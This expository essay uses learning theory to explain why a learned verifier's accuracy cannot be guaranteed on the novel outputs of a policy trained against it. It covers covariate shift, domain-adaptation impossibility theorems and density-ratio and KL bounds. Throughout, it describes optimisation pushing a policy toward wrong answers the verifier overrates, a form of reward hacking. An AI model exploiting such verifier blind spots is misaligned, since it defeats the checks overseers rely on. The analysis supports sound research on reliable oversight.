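# Support mismatch and the impossibility of guarantees on novel policy outputs

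## Learned verifiers, optimised policies and the meaning of support

In machine learning, a verifier judges whether an answer to a problem is correct, and the policy is the model that writes the answers. A verifier can be a few lines of code that compare a number with an answer key, a test suite that runs a program, or a second neural network that reads a solution and returns a score. The neural network is called a learned verifier because developers train it on answers labelled correct or incorrect, then apply it to unlabelled answers. Learned verifiers are attractive because much reasoning, such as a proof in ordinary English, can't be checked against an answer key.

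The policy changes during training in response to the verifier's scores, and by the end it may write kinds of answers that the verifier's training set never contained. Learning theorists have proved that, without further assumptions, no training method can guarantee the verifier's accuracy on such answers. The scope of this result depends on a few definitions.

### How developers train a verifier and use it

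In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) set out a recipe that later work still uses. They fine-tuned a language model for two passes on 7,500 grade-school arithmetic problems, sampled 100 solutions to each problem, and labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final number alone. They then trained a second model to predict the label, using triples of problem, solution and label. *V-STaR* (2024), a later method for training verifiers, uses the same data format. These labels are easy to produce but slightly noisy, because a solution that reaches the right number by bad reasoning is labelled correct.

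Proofs take more effort to label. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians scored sampled proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). During training, the verifier received a reward of 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the mathematician's score and s′ is the verifier's.

A trained verifier can be used for best-of-N selection, in which the policy generates N answers and the system returns the one the verifier scores highest. Cobbe and colleagues mostly used N = 100. When they raised N further, the share of problems solved rose until about 400 samples and then began to fall. They attributed the fall to the search finding wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. This explanation is plausible. If one answer in a thousand has an odd feature that the verifier overrates, the probability of at least one such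 answer among 100 samples is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10%. Among 400 samples it is about 33%, and any such answer may get the highest score.

The verifier's score can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which alters the policy itself. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes a widely copied version. For each question the policy writes 16 answers, each answer gets a reward r, and the algorithm computes how far each one stands above its group:

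A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

If the verifier accepts 4 of the 16, each accepted answer has an A of about +1.7 and each rejected one about −0.6. The update then makes the accepted answers more probable and the rejected ones less probable. A penalty discourages the policy from moving far from a reference model, which is usually the policy as it was before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-AI replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the drift but did not cap the total distance from the starting model.

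For mathematics and code, DeepSeek-AI used fixed rules to compute rewards and avoided learned reward models because it had seen policies exploit them during long training. Shao and colleagues wanted proofs, which they had no fixed rule for scoring, so they used a learned verifier to supply the reward.

### One school problem and three ways to answer it

A policy can answer the question "What is the sum of the first ten odd numbers?" with algebra, geometry or code. In the algebraic solution, the k-th odd number is 2k − 1, so the sum is 2 × 55 − 10 = 100. The geometric solution starts with a single tile and adds L-shaped strips of 3, 5, 7 tiles and so on. Each strip completes the next larger square, and the tenth square has 10 × 10 = 100 tiles. The code solution is a line of Python, `sum(2*k - 1 for k in range(1, 11))`, which also returns 100.

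Suppose developers have trained a verifier on thousands of algebraic solutions to problems like this, some right and some wrong, all in prose. Let P be the distribution those training answers came from, and Q the distribution of the answers the verifier now has to judge. (Strictly, both are distributions over problem-answer pairs, but here only the answers change.) After some reinforcement learning, the policy has begun to answer with tiles and with Python.

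The verifier can make two kinds of error. Rejecting the tile argument would be a false rejection. If the policy writes `range(1, 10)`, which in Python stops at 9, the program drops the last term and returns 81, and accepting that program would be a false acceptance. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, defines the false acceptance rate as the share of incorrect answers that are accepted and the false rejection rate as the share of correct answers that are rejected. Keeping the rates separate matters because a useless verifier that rejects everything would still have a false acceptance rate of zero.

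None of this changes whether a given answer is correct. The tile argument is valid no matter who writes it or how often. Statisticians call it covariate shift when the inputs change in frequency but the correct label of each input stays the same. This is the mild case, because everything the verifier learned about algebra remains true.

The support of a distribution is the set of outputs to which it gives positive probability. Taken literally, this definition excludes almost nothing for a language model. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that the last layer of such a model gives every token, and therefore every finite text, some positive probability, unless the sampling rules cut off the tail. By this definition, the tile argument was in the support from the beginning. In practice, an output with probability s appears at least once in n independent samples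 with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n. Cobbe and colleagues' recipe yields 750,000 labelled solutions. If tile arguments made up one solution in ten million, the chance that at least one would be among them is about 7%.

*Support mismatch* here means that Q assigns probability to outputs that have zero probability under P, or so little that no training sample contained them. The density ratio, which is an output's probability under Q divided by its probability under P, puts both cases on one scale, with an infinite value in the first case and a very large one in the second.

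### New strategies and new formats

The tile argument and the Python line are both new to the verifier. The tile argument uses a new strategy, and judging it requires knowing why an L-shaped strip completes a square. The Python line adds up the same terms, 2k − 1, as the algebra, but in a new format. Many real outputs are new in both ways, such as a program that tries every whole number until one satisfies an equation, where the algebraic solution would have solved for x.

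A new format may cause a verifier to make mistakes even when the mathematics is familiar. Even rule-based checkers have trouble with notation. A checker that compares strings may reject "0.5" where the key has "1/2", and Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference answer. A new format also introduces new kinds of error. No algebraic solution in prose contains the mistake of stopping a `range` one step early, so no labelled example could have taught the verifier to look for it. Support is defined over texts, so a familiar argument still counts as unfamiliar when it is written in a new notation.

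The distinction does affect the remedy. Translating a program back into prose before the verifier reads it removes the mismatch, provided the translation is faithful. Turning the tile argument into algebra, however, requires doing the mathematics again.

Protein designers face much the same problem. In *Is novelty predictable?*, Fannjiang and Listgarten (2023) distinguish proteins with a new sequence, proteins with a new structure, and proteins with property values nobody has yet observed. A new sequence that folds and works as before roughly corresponds to a new format. They also stress that novelty comes in degrees. This is true of solutions too, since a tile argument is closer to school algebra than a proof by probability would be.

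### Three distributions that are easy to confuse

Discussions of verifiers often conflate P, Q and the distribution of the starting model's outputs. The school example, with invented numbers, shows how they differ. Suppose the developers sampled solutions from the starting model and discarded those written as code because they wanted readable training data.

| Kind of answer | Starting model | P (verifier's training data) | Q (optimised policy) | Density ratio, Q to P |
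|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra in prose | 95% | practically 100% | 30% | 0.3 |
| Python code | 5% | 0 | 60% | infinite |
| Tile argument | 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 10 million | 10% | about a million |

The starting model can readily produce code, but code is entirely outside the verifier's range. The opposite can also happen. If the developers had added a schoolbook's worth of tile arguments to the verifier's training data, geometry would be inside P even though the starting model would still hardly ever produce it.

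Shifts like the one in the code row do happen. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch on known mixtures of mathematical data, then applied reinforcement learning on school problems with a reward for the right final answer. One model with 150 million parameters initially wrote 28% of its solutions in the Python style of one dataset and 62% in the style of another, but within a single pass over the problems it was writing mostly in the first style. Models with a billion parameters tended to move towards natural language instead, so even the direction of the shift is hard to predict. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) rewarded two models for obeying explicit instructions about the form of a response, then gave them competition mathematics problems. The first token that the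 trained policies favoured had a mean probability of only 1.9% in one starting model and 0.4% in the other. Researchers still dispute whether reinforcement learning can carry a policy as far from its starting model as the tile row describes.

That dispute is about how Q compares with the starting model. Resolving it would not settle whether the verifier is judging outputs like those it was trained on, because P can differ from both. In Cobbe and colleagues' work P and the starting model nearly coincide, since the same model wrote the training solutions and the test-time candidates. Shao and colleagues drew their first proofs from one model, prompted to revise its work over several rounds, and then trained a proof writer that began as a copy of the verifier. The gap was deliberate in *AutoPyVerifier* (2026), a method that induces small executable verifiers from examples. The examples were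 outputs of GPT-4.1, and the researchers then applied the verifiers to outputs of other models. The verifiers often transferred well, with gains of up to 54.4 points of F1, a score that combines precision and recall, but in a few settings they gave no gain or a slight loss.

### A shift that the verifier helps to cause

Most research on changing data assumes that the model doesn't cause the change. For example, a hospital may buy a new scanner that produces slightly different images for its diagnostic model, but it didn't choose the scanner because those images cause the model to make mistakes. *WILDS* (2020), a standard benchmark for such shifts, covers only cases where the data distribution is independent of the model, which excludes feedback loops.

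When a policy is optimised against a learned verifier, its outputs are no longer independent of the verifier's training data. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) calls this structure feedback covariate shift. Training data come from a fixed distribution, and the model fitted to them determines a new distribution of inputs. The test input is drawn from this new distribution, while the rule that assigns its true label stays the same. The paper was written with proteins in mind, but a policy trained on a verifier's scores fits this description closely. Performative prediction, the subject of the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), is broader because it includes cases where deploying a model changes the outcome it predicts, as with a self-fulfilling forecast, whereas a verifier's verdict does not change whether a sum is correct.

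The loop moves Q towards whatever the verifier accepts. Suppose a verifier that has learned nothing about Python passes some faulty programs and fails some good ones. Because only programs that pass are rewarded, training makes those faulty programs more common and those good ones rarer. Gupta and Joshi make the same point about the group-based algorithm described above, which amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false acceptances. The same problem can arise without training. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that uses the verifier to find the faulty step in its solution, replaces that step and tries again until a solution passes. That solution may be unlike anything in P, so a low error rate on P gives no assurance that it is correct. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues,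 2026) drops the assumption of a fixed distribution altogether because of this feedback loop.

One can retrain the verifier on labels collected from Q, as Shao and colleagues did repeatedly with new proofs that were hard for their verifier. But the labels come after the policy has changed, and optimising against the retrained verifier changes it again. Fannjiang and Listgarten call this a chicken-and-egg dilemma, because fitting the model to the designs it will have to evaluate requires knowing those designs before fitting it.

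### What a promise in advance would have to say

Learning theory does offer a guarantee about P. In its usual "probably approximately correct" form, the guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training sample, the learned verifier errs on at most a fraction ε of new answers from P. For a finite set H of candidate verifiers, one of them perfect, Balcan and colleagues show in their 2025 paper that (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) labelled solutions are enough. With a million candidates, ε = 2% and δ = 1%, that is only about 920 solutions. A candidate that errs often on P will very probably misjudge at least one of them, so a candidate that judges them all correctly is probably accurate on P. But the sample contains no Python programs, so it cannot rule out a candidate that errs only on those.

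In the table, algebra makes up 30% of answers under Q. If the verifier errs on 2% of algebraic answers, and those that remain under Q resemble the old ones, algebra contributes 0.3 × 2% = 0.6% to the error rate under Q. The other 70% of answers could contribute between 0% and 70%, so we can only say beforehand that the error rate lies between 0.6% and 70.6%.

The verifier's error may well turn out to be near the bottom of that range. A verifier built on a large language model has been trained on plenty of Python and some geometry before it is given any labelled solutions, and experiments can measure how such verifiers tend to do on unfamiliar answers. A guarantee, however, has to hold for every way the unseen answers might be right or wrong that is compatible with the labelled data and the developer's other assumptions. The question is therefore what a developer with labelled answers from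 P and none from Q must assume in order to state a useful upper limit on the verifier's error under Q before the policy has produced a single answer.

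## Proofs that accuracy cannot be guaranteed outside the training distribution

If a developer assumes nothing about the unfamiliar answers, no guarantee of a verifier's accuracy on them can beat what a coin toss would achieve. Let R be a set of answers that have zero probability under P and total probability q under Q. Let f and g be two labellings (complete specifications of which answers are correct) that agree on every answer outside R and disagree on every answer inside it. All the training answers lie outside R, so the training set is the same whether f or g is true, and training produces the same verifier, or the same mixture of verifiers if training involves randomness. Any verdict on an answer in R is right under one labelling and wrong under the other. The verifier's errors on R under f and under g therefore add up to exactly q, so at least one of them is q/2 or more.

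In the school example, tile arguments make up 10% of the optimised policy's answers. Suppose for simplicity that P gives them zero probability, and that half of them count the strips properly while the other half miscount the corner tile of every strip. Under f, the proper counts are correct and the miscounts are incorrect, and under g the reverse holds. Any mathematician can see that f is true, but the labelled algebra is consistent with both f and g.

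| Verdicts on tile arguments | Error if f is true | Error if g is true |
|---|---|---|
| Accept proper counts, reject miscounts | 0% | 10% |
| Accept everything | 5% | 5% |
| Toss a coin for each answer | 5% | 5% |
| Reject proper counts, accept miscounts | 10% | 0% |

No verifier can get both numbers below 5%. If R also includes the Python programs, q rises to 70% and the lower bound to 35%. Familiar algebra adds 0.6%, so the lowest error rate a developer could promise for the whole of Q is 35.6%.

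More labelled algebra or a larger network would not lower the floor, because the argument does not depend on the number of training answers or the size of the network. The argument does not apply to a verifier that may abstain, since it need not give a verdict on R. If the verifier must always answer, the developer needs information that rules out g, for instance that counting works the same way in pictures as in symbols. Learning theorists have asked which general assumptions can rule out g, preferably ones that a developer could justify without labelling any answers from Q.

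### Three assumptions about P and Q

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) studies a learner that has more information than a developer who has seen nothing from Q. The learner receives m labelled answers from P and n unlabelled answers from Q, then outputs a verifier for use on Q. (The paper swaps the letters P and Q.) Unlabelled answers are easy to get in reinforcement learning because the policy generates them by the thousand. In the paper, a set of assumptions is sufficient if a single learner succeeds for every P and Q that satisfy them. The learner succeeds if, for any ε and δ, there are sample sizes m and n at which, with probability at least 1 − δ, its error under Q is within ε of the lowest error that any verifier in a class H achieves under Q.

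They considered three assumptions common in research on domain adaptation, which studies how to learn from one distribution and do well on another. Covariate shift requires each answer to have the same correct label under P and Q. The distance assumption concerns only the inputs. For any two verifiers in H, the probability that they disagree on an answer may differ between P and Q, and the largest such difference, d, must be small (some papers double it). The joint-error assumption requires some verifier in H to do well on both distributions, so that λ, the lowest combined error under P and Q of any verifier in H, is close to zero.

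The distance d depends on the class H as well as on the distributions. If H contained only a verifier that accepts everything and one that rejects everything, d would be zero for any P and Q, because the two verifiers disagree on every answer and the set of all answers has probability 1 under both distributions.

### Why covariate shift adds so little

An example from the paper shows how weak the covariate shift assumption can be. In it, 1,000 points lie along a line, numbered in order. P is uniform over the odd-numbered points, which are all incorrect answers, and Q is uniform over the even-numbered points, which are all correct. H consists of threshold rules, each accepting every point to the left of some position and rejecting the rest.

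Covariate shift holds here because no point occurs under both distributions, so no point can change its label. The distance d is only 1/500, because two thresholds disagree on an interval, and the numbers of P points and Q points in any interval differ by at most one. Each distribution is also very easy to classify on its own, since one constant label is correct for all its points. Yet the threshold that classifies P perfectly rejects everything, so it is wrong on every point of Q.

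Nearly identical solutions to a mathematics problem can have opposite labels. For example, one may use `range(1, 11)` and the other `range(1, 10)`, which differ by one character. Ben-David and colleagues also point out that when the domain is much larger than the samples, the same input will rarely appear in both samples, so almost any pattern of labels is compatible with covariate shift. This is normally true of long solutions written by a language model, which seldom match word for word. The problem remains even if the missing points are given a very small probability under the training distribution P, since this would leave the examples in the proofs essentially unchanged.

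They use the interleaved points to prove that covariate shift and a small distance are not enough to guarantee accuracy under Q. The proof is the coin-toss argument with q = 1. The labels of the odd points stay fixed, while the even points are either all correct or all incorrect. The learner receives the same data in both cases, so whatever verifier it outputs, its errors under Q in the two cases add up to 1.

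We can divide all possible training samples into two groups. Samples in the first group lead the learner to an error of at least 1/2 if the even points are correct. All other samples lead it to an error above 1/2 if the even points are incorrect. At least one group has probability 1/2 or more, so under the corresponding labelling the error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. Such a labelling exists for every learner and every sample size.

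Covariate shift and a good joint verifier do not suffice either. The proof uses a case in which some threshold does well on both distributions but the learner cannot tell which one. Suppose P is spread over the line from 0 to 1, and all its answers are correct except those between 0.97 and 0.99. On the last hundredth of the line, P occupies only odd points, which are correct, and Q lies entirely on the even points between them. If the even points are correct, accepting everything gives 2% error on P and none on Q. If they are incorrect, rejecting everything from 0.97 onwards gives 1% error on P and none on Q. So λ is at most 2% either way. But the labelled data are the same in both cases, and the same sorting of samples again gives an error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

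This matters for verifiers because the joint-error assumption is the one a developer is most likely to find plausible. A large language model can surely represent some verifier that is good at both algebra and tile arguments, but by the theorem, its existence does not guarantee that training on algebra will find it.

Both theorems apply to more than thresholds. The theorem about distance covers any class whose VC dimension (the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way) is much smaller than the size of the domain. The theorem about joint error covers any class that has, on some part of the domain, more than two acceptance regions nested inside one another, as straight-line classifiers do.

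### The pair of assumptions that does suffice

A small distance and a good joint verifier are together enough, and the proof is short. Let h be any verifier in H, and let h\* be the best joint one. If h is wrong about an answer from Q, then either h\* is wrong about it too or the two disagree, so

error of h under Q ≤ error of h\* under Q + Q(h and h\* disagree).

By the definition of d, the last term is at most P(h and h\* disagree) + d. Wherever h and h\* disagree, one of them is wrong, so P(h and h\* disagree) is at most the sum of their errors under P. Putting these together gives

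error of h under Q ≤ error of h under P + d + λ.

If the error on P is 2%, the distance is 3% and λ is 1%, the error on Q is at most 6%. The derivation does not use the covariate shift assumption, and Ben-David and colleagues conclude that this assumption is redundant when the other two hold.

The bound is useless for the school example. A class as rich as a neural network contains two verifiers that agree on all prose algebra and disagree on everything written as code or tiles. The set where they disagree has practically no probability under P and 70% under Q, so d is at least about 70%, and the bound is no better than the 70.6% that followed from knowing nothing. A less rich class would make d smaller but would be less likely to contain a good joint verifier.

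The developer can estimate d from unlabelled answers alone when the class has finite VC dimension. But as Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, estimating λ usually takes some labels from Q, which the developer lacks.

### Reweighting the labelled answers

A developer with unlabelled answers from Q could also use them in training. Reweighting multiplies each labelled answer by its density ratio, so that kinds of answer that are common under Q count for more. Under covariate shift, the weighted error on the training set then converges to the error under Q, provided that P gives enough probability to everything Q produces. This condition is needed because no weight can make up for an example that isn't in the training set. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, note that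 without it the method cannot be applied as it stands.

Ben-David and colleagues examined a variant that chooses the weights to bring the labelled sample as close as possible to the unlabelled one, measured by d. They give one case where it works perfectly and one where it fails completely. In both, P is uniform between 0 and 1, and its answers are correct except for those between 0.7 and 0.9. Q is uniform between 0.9 and 1. (The paper uses a general ε in place of 0.1.) The best threshold rule on P rejects everything from 0.7 onwards and has an error of 10%, while accepting everything would give an error of 20%.

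If the answers from Q are all correct, the threshold trained on P rejects every one of them, for an error of 100%. Reweighting emphasises the labelled answers above 0.9, which are correct, so the learner switches to accepting everything and its error on Q tends to zero as the samples grow. If the answers from Q are all incorrect, the plain threshold is right about all of them, and reweighting drives the error towards 100%. The learner cannot distinguish these two cases from the labelled answers from P and the unlabelled answers from Q.

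This failure involves a change of labels, however, because answers above 0.9 are correct under P and incorrect under Q, which violates covariate shift. It therefore doesn't count against reweighting where P covers Q and labels stay fixed, as they do for mathematical solutions. But reweighting can also fail with fixed labels when the supports separate. In the construction with odd and even points at the end of the line, reweighting favours the labelled odd points and so extends their label to the even points, where it may be wrong. The equivalent for a verifier is giving extra weight to the labelled prose solutions that most resemble tile arguments, which helps if the resemblance is related to correctness but may hurt if it is a matter of vocabulary.

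### Sample sizes that grow with the domain

Covering Q with P does not by itself settle the matter. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, proved that the learner may need enormous samples even under assumptions that look very generous. Every answer is at least half as probable under P as under Q, the distance d is zero, and the learner knows that one of two verifiers, "accept everything" or "reject everything", is perfect on Q. A single labelled answer from Q would reveal which. Without one, no learner can get its error below ε with probability 1 − δ (for ε + δ < 1/2) if its labelled and unlabelled samples together number fewer than

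√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) · |X|),

where |X| is the number of possible answers.

The square root can be explained with a deck of |X| different cards, split into two equal halves, one "correct" and one "incorrect". The learner sees a labelled sample from the whole deck and an unlabelled sample from one half, and must identify that half. If the cards have no other pattern, a card helps only if it appears in both samples. As in the birthday problem, such a match becomes likely only when the sample sizes approach the square root of |X|. Learning theorists call this the Left/Right problem, and *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2025) reuses it to prove lower bounds for learners that see labelled examples of only one class.

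With ε and δ both at 10% and a trillion possible answers, the bound is about 775,000 examples, close to the 750,000 solutions in Cobbe and colleagues' recipe. Real domains are far larger. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^470 possible texts of 100 tokens, and because the bound grows with the square root of that number, it rises to roughly 10^235 examples.

Ben-David and Urner also proved a version of the theorem for the case where similar answers tend to have similar labels, which lets a learner generalise from one answer to its neighbours. If answers are points in a d-dimensional cube and the labels satisfy a smoothness condition with constant L, the |X| in the formula becomes (L + 1)^d. With L = 3 and 20 dimensions, the learner needs about 810,000 examples, and each further dimension doubles the number.

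They also found nearly matching upper bounds, which show how unlabelled answers can help. The learner discards every labelled answer from a region that contains no unlabelled answers from Q, then picks the verifier that does best on the rest. In the card game, a large enough unlabelled sample covers nearly all of its half, so the remaining labelled cards all have the same label. Most of the large sample can then be unlabelled, but P must still cover Q.

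*PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) objects to the theorem on the grounds that the card game's labels have no pattern, so nobody could learn them from a modest sample even if P and Q were the same. The proof therefore has no bearing on problems that would be easy without the shift. This objection is fair, and it agrees with a positive result in Ben-David's lecture slides, *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (2012). If a class of finite VC dimension contains a perfect verifier for P, and no answer is much rarer under P than under Q, then labelled answers from P are enough to learn a verifier that is accurate on Q. Verifiers do learn to judge familiar solutions from a few thousand examples, so their situation is closer to this one than to the card game. But when the policy changes its strategy, they lack the coverage that this result requires.

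### Representations that make old and new answers look alike

The sufficient pair of conditions includes a small distance between P and Q, so a developer could try to reduce that distance. The verifier would read features of each answer instead of the answer itself, and the developer would choose features whose distribution is the same under P and Q. In a popular method, one network computes the features and a second learns to predict from them which distribution an input came from. The first network learns to produce features that make this prediction fail, while a classifier learns to use the same features to perform well on the labelled data.

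This drives down two of the three terms in the bound, the error under P and the distance. The third, λ, now refers to verifiers that use only the features, and it may rise unnoticed. Johansson and colleagues give an example with points in a square. P occupies the upper left and lower right quarters, Q occupies the other two, and a point is correct if it lies in the upper half. Under both distributions, each coordinate is spread evenly across its range, so either one alone is a perfectly aligned feature. Either one also gives a perfect verifier for P, because there the points on the left are exactly the points at the top. On Q, the vertical verifier is still always right, but the horizontal one is always wrong.

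The same could happen with written solutions. Suppose that in the training data all the long solutions are valid and all the short ones invalid, in equal numbers, and that the optimised policy writes long invalid solutions and short valid ones, again in equal numbers. Length and validity are both aligned features and predict the training labels perfectly. Johansson and colleagues stress that a good aligned feature exists in their example, but that no method could identify it from the data.

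Alignment can even make a solvable problem unsolvable. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which P is uniform between −1 and 0 with the correct answers in the right half, and Q is uniform between 1 and 2 with the correct answers in the left half. A verifier that accepts everything between −0.5 and 1.5 is perfect on both. Shifting P one unit to the right and Q one unit to the left aligns them perfectly, since both become uniform between 0 and 1, but the correct answers are still in the right half for P and the left half for Q. Every verifier that reads only the shifted position then has errors on P and Q that sum to exactly 1, so reducing its error on the labelled data from P increases its error on the new data from Q by the same amount.

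A further difficulty arises when the share of correct answers changes, as it should if reinforcement learning works. A verifier that uses perfectly aligned features must accept the same share of answers under P and Q. If 50% of the training answers are correct and 90% of the policy's new answers are, the verifier's error rates under P and Q must add up to at least 40%. Zhao and colleagues prove a looser lower bound on this sum that also covers imperfect alignment and gives about 7% here.

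They then trained such a system to transfer between three collections of digit images (handwritten digits, postal digits and house numbers) with different digit frequencies. In all four transfers they plotted, accuracy on the new collection rose within ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the labelled collection kept improving. The decline fits their theory, but these four runs alone cannot show that the difference in frequencies caused it.

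Translating a Python program into prose before the verifier reads it is also a change of representation, and it has the same weakness. A translator that silently corrected `range(1, 10)` to "the first ten odd numbers" would turn a wrong program into familiar-looking prose, and the verifier could not detect the error. The method therefore needs the extra assumption that the translation is faithful. Unlabelled answers can't confirm this assumption, but a developer can test it by running programs.

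### Worst cases and typical cases

All these theorems show that for every learner there is some labelling on which it does badly. They do not imply that a given verifier will do badly on the actual labelling. Ben-David and colleagues remark that domain adaptation clearly works in practice, for animals and people as well as machines. The impossibility results in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with imperfect verifiers, also do not apply if knowledge of the task rules out the competing labellings used in the proofs.

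One reply to the theorems is that nobody chooses real labellings to defeat a learner. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) develops this reply for machine learning in general. It argues that real problems share a great deal of structure and that neural networks are biased towards solutions with this structure, particularly labellings with a short description. In the tile example, f has the short description "valid arguments are correct", while g needs the added clause "except with tiles, where it is the reverse". A learner biased towards short descriptions will choose f.

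I think the reply is right about that example, but simplicity can also favour the wrong labelling.

When long solutions in the training data are always valid, "long solutions are correct" is a simpler rule than any description of what makes an argument valid. Preferring simpler rules therefore helps only when the true labelling is the simplest one that fits the labelled answers.

*On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Dong, Liu and Mao, 2025) replaces the worst case with an average over a prior, which is a probability distribution over combinations of P, Q and the true labelling. The best possible learner keeps every labelling that fits the data, weights each by its plausibility, and takes a vote on each new answer. If f is 99% plausible and g is 1% plausible, the vote follows f, and the expected error on R is 1% of q instead of half of q.

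On this view, a lack of overlap need not make a problem hard. In one of their examples, inputs lie on a circle, and a straight line through the centre, equally likely to point in any direction, separates the two labels. P covers one quarter of the circle. If Q covers the opposite quarter, the best learner makes no errors, because each point in Q lies directly opposite a point in P and must have the opposite label. If Q covers a neighbouring quarter, the best learner errs on 12.5% of answers on average, and on 25% in the hardest cases. The supports are disjoint in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the problem's structure relates the unseen labels to the seen ones.

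The result is only as good as the prior, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners often cannot specify a prior precisely. For a verifier, the prior would have to cover every kind of argument a policy might produce.

Their average also leaves out the feedback between policy and verifier, because their model fixes Q before the learner sees any data. Nobody chooses the labels to defeat the verifier, but optimising the policy against it determines which answers it has to judge. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot policies, describes how this optimisation drives a policy towards inputs that the verifier wrongly scores highly. A verifier might misjudge only 1% of the tile arguments found in textbooks and still do much worse on those that a policy learns to write for it.

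## Calculations for outputs that are rare in the training data but not absent

The coin-toss argument concerns answers with zero probability under P, but a language model assigns every finite text some positive probability. If developers draw the verifier's training answers from such a model and keep all of them, nothing lies strictly outside P, and the proof as worded does not apply. This helps developers little, because what they can guarantee about an answer then depends on its probability under P, which may be tiny for a new strategy or format.

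### What a finite sample misses

Suppose a kind of answer has a probability of one in a million under P, and the developer labels 100,000 answers. The chance that none is of this kind is (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 90%. In those cases the developer has the same data as if the probability had been zero.

The coin-toss argument therefore still holds, with a slightly lower floor. Let R, the set of unfamiliar answers, have probability q under Q as before, but s instead of zero under P. A sample of n answers misses R with probability (1 − s)^n, and the argument then applies unchanged, so the floor falls from q/2 to q(1 − s)^n/2. If tile arguments make up 10% of Q and one in a million of P, and n is about 100,000, the floor is 4.5%, compared with 5% when P excludes them.

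The developer would need about three million labelled answers to have a 95% chance of seeing even one tile argument. A verifier would still learn very little from one example about what makes such arguments valid.

### How much the error can grow from P to Q

Density ratios give a guarantee that doesn't depend on how the verifier works. Let E be the set of answers that it misjudges, and let W be the largest density ratio of any answer. The error under Q is the sum of Q(x) over all x in E. Writing Q(x) as (Q(x)/P(x)) × P(x), and replacing each ratio with W, gives

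error under Q ≤ W × error under P.

If no answer is more than three times as probable under the policy's distribution Q as under the training distribution P, a 2% error on P means an error of at most 6% on Q.

For long texts, however, W is rarely that small. A language model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for the tokens. Suppose reinforcement learning makes each token of a 500-token answer 5% more probable, for example from 40% to 42%. The density ratio of the whole answer is then 1.05^500, or about 4 × 10^10. To guarantee an error of at most 1% under Q, the developer would need an error below 2.5 × 10^−13 under P. Confirming that at 95% confidence would take about 12 trillion labelled answers with no mistakes. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, also remark that the assumption of bounded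 ratios has become unlikely to hold as models write longer answers, except where answers are simply right or wrong.

The bound is often very loose because it applies the largest ratio to every misjudged answer. A policy that only changes its phrasing may have very large ratios for individual texts and still write misjudged answers no more often than before. The relevant ratio is Q(E)/P(E), which measures the change in how often misjudged answers occur, but the developer can't measure Q(E) without labels for outputs from Q.

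### How little KL divergence it takes

Developers usually keep a policy close to its reference model by penalising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln(Q(x)/P(x)),

which is the average logarithm of the density ratio over answers drawn from Q. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If the verifier's training answers came from the reference model, a small KL divergence means that Q is close to P in this sense.

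Suppose the verifier misjudges 1% of answers under P, and a policy writes only those answers, in their original proportions. Each is 100 times as probable as before, so the KL divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. Spread over 500 tokens, that is less than 0.01 nats per token. Rarer errors cost only slightly more:

| Share of errors under P | Least KL divergence if half of Q's answers are errors | Least KL divergence if all are |
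|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.6 nats | 4.6 nats |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.9 nats | 9.2 nats |
| 1 in a million | 6.2 nats | 13.8 nats |

To guarantee through KL divergence alone that a 1% error rate at most doubles, a developer would have to keep the policy within 0.004 nats of P. This limit would also prevent most improvement. If the starting model solves a problem 1% of the time, a policy that always solves it is 4.6 nats away, the same distance as a policy that produces only errors.

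### What optimisation adds

The table shows how close a bad policy can be, but not that a developer would end up with one. Selecting answers by the verifier's score can produce such a policy. Suppose 1% of the starting model's answers are incorrect and get higher verifier scores than all the others. Best-of-100 then returns one of them with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, and best-of-400 does so 98% of the time. If errors were unrelated to scores, best-of-N would return one of these answers 1% of the time for any N.

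The shift here comes entirely from picking the candidate with the top score. The policy that generates the candidates hasn't changed, and it may be the same one that generated the verifier's training data. The size of the shift is limited because an answer can be selected only if it is among the N samples, and the probability of that is at most N times the answer's probability under P. Sriraman and Block use this fact to show that best-of-N has a density ratio of at most N, so errors grow at most N-fold. The example comes close to that limit when N is small.

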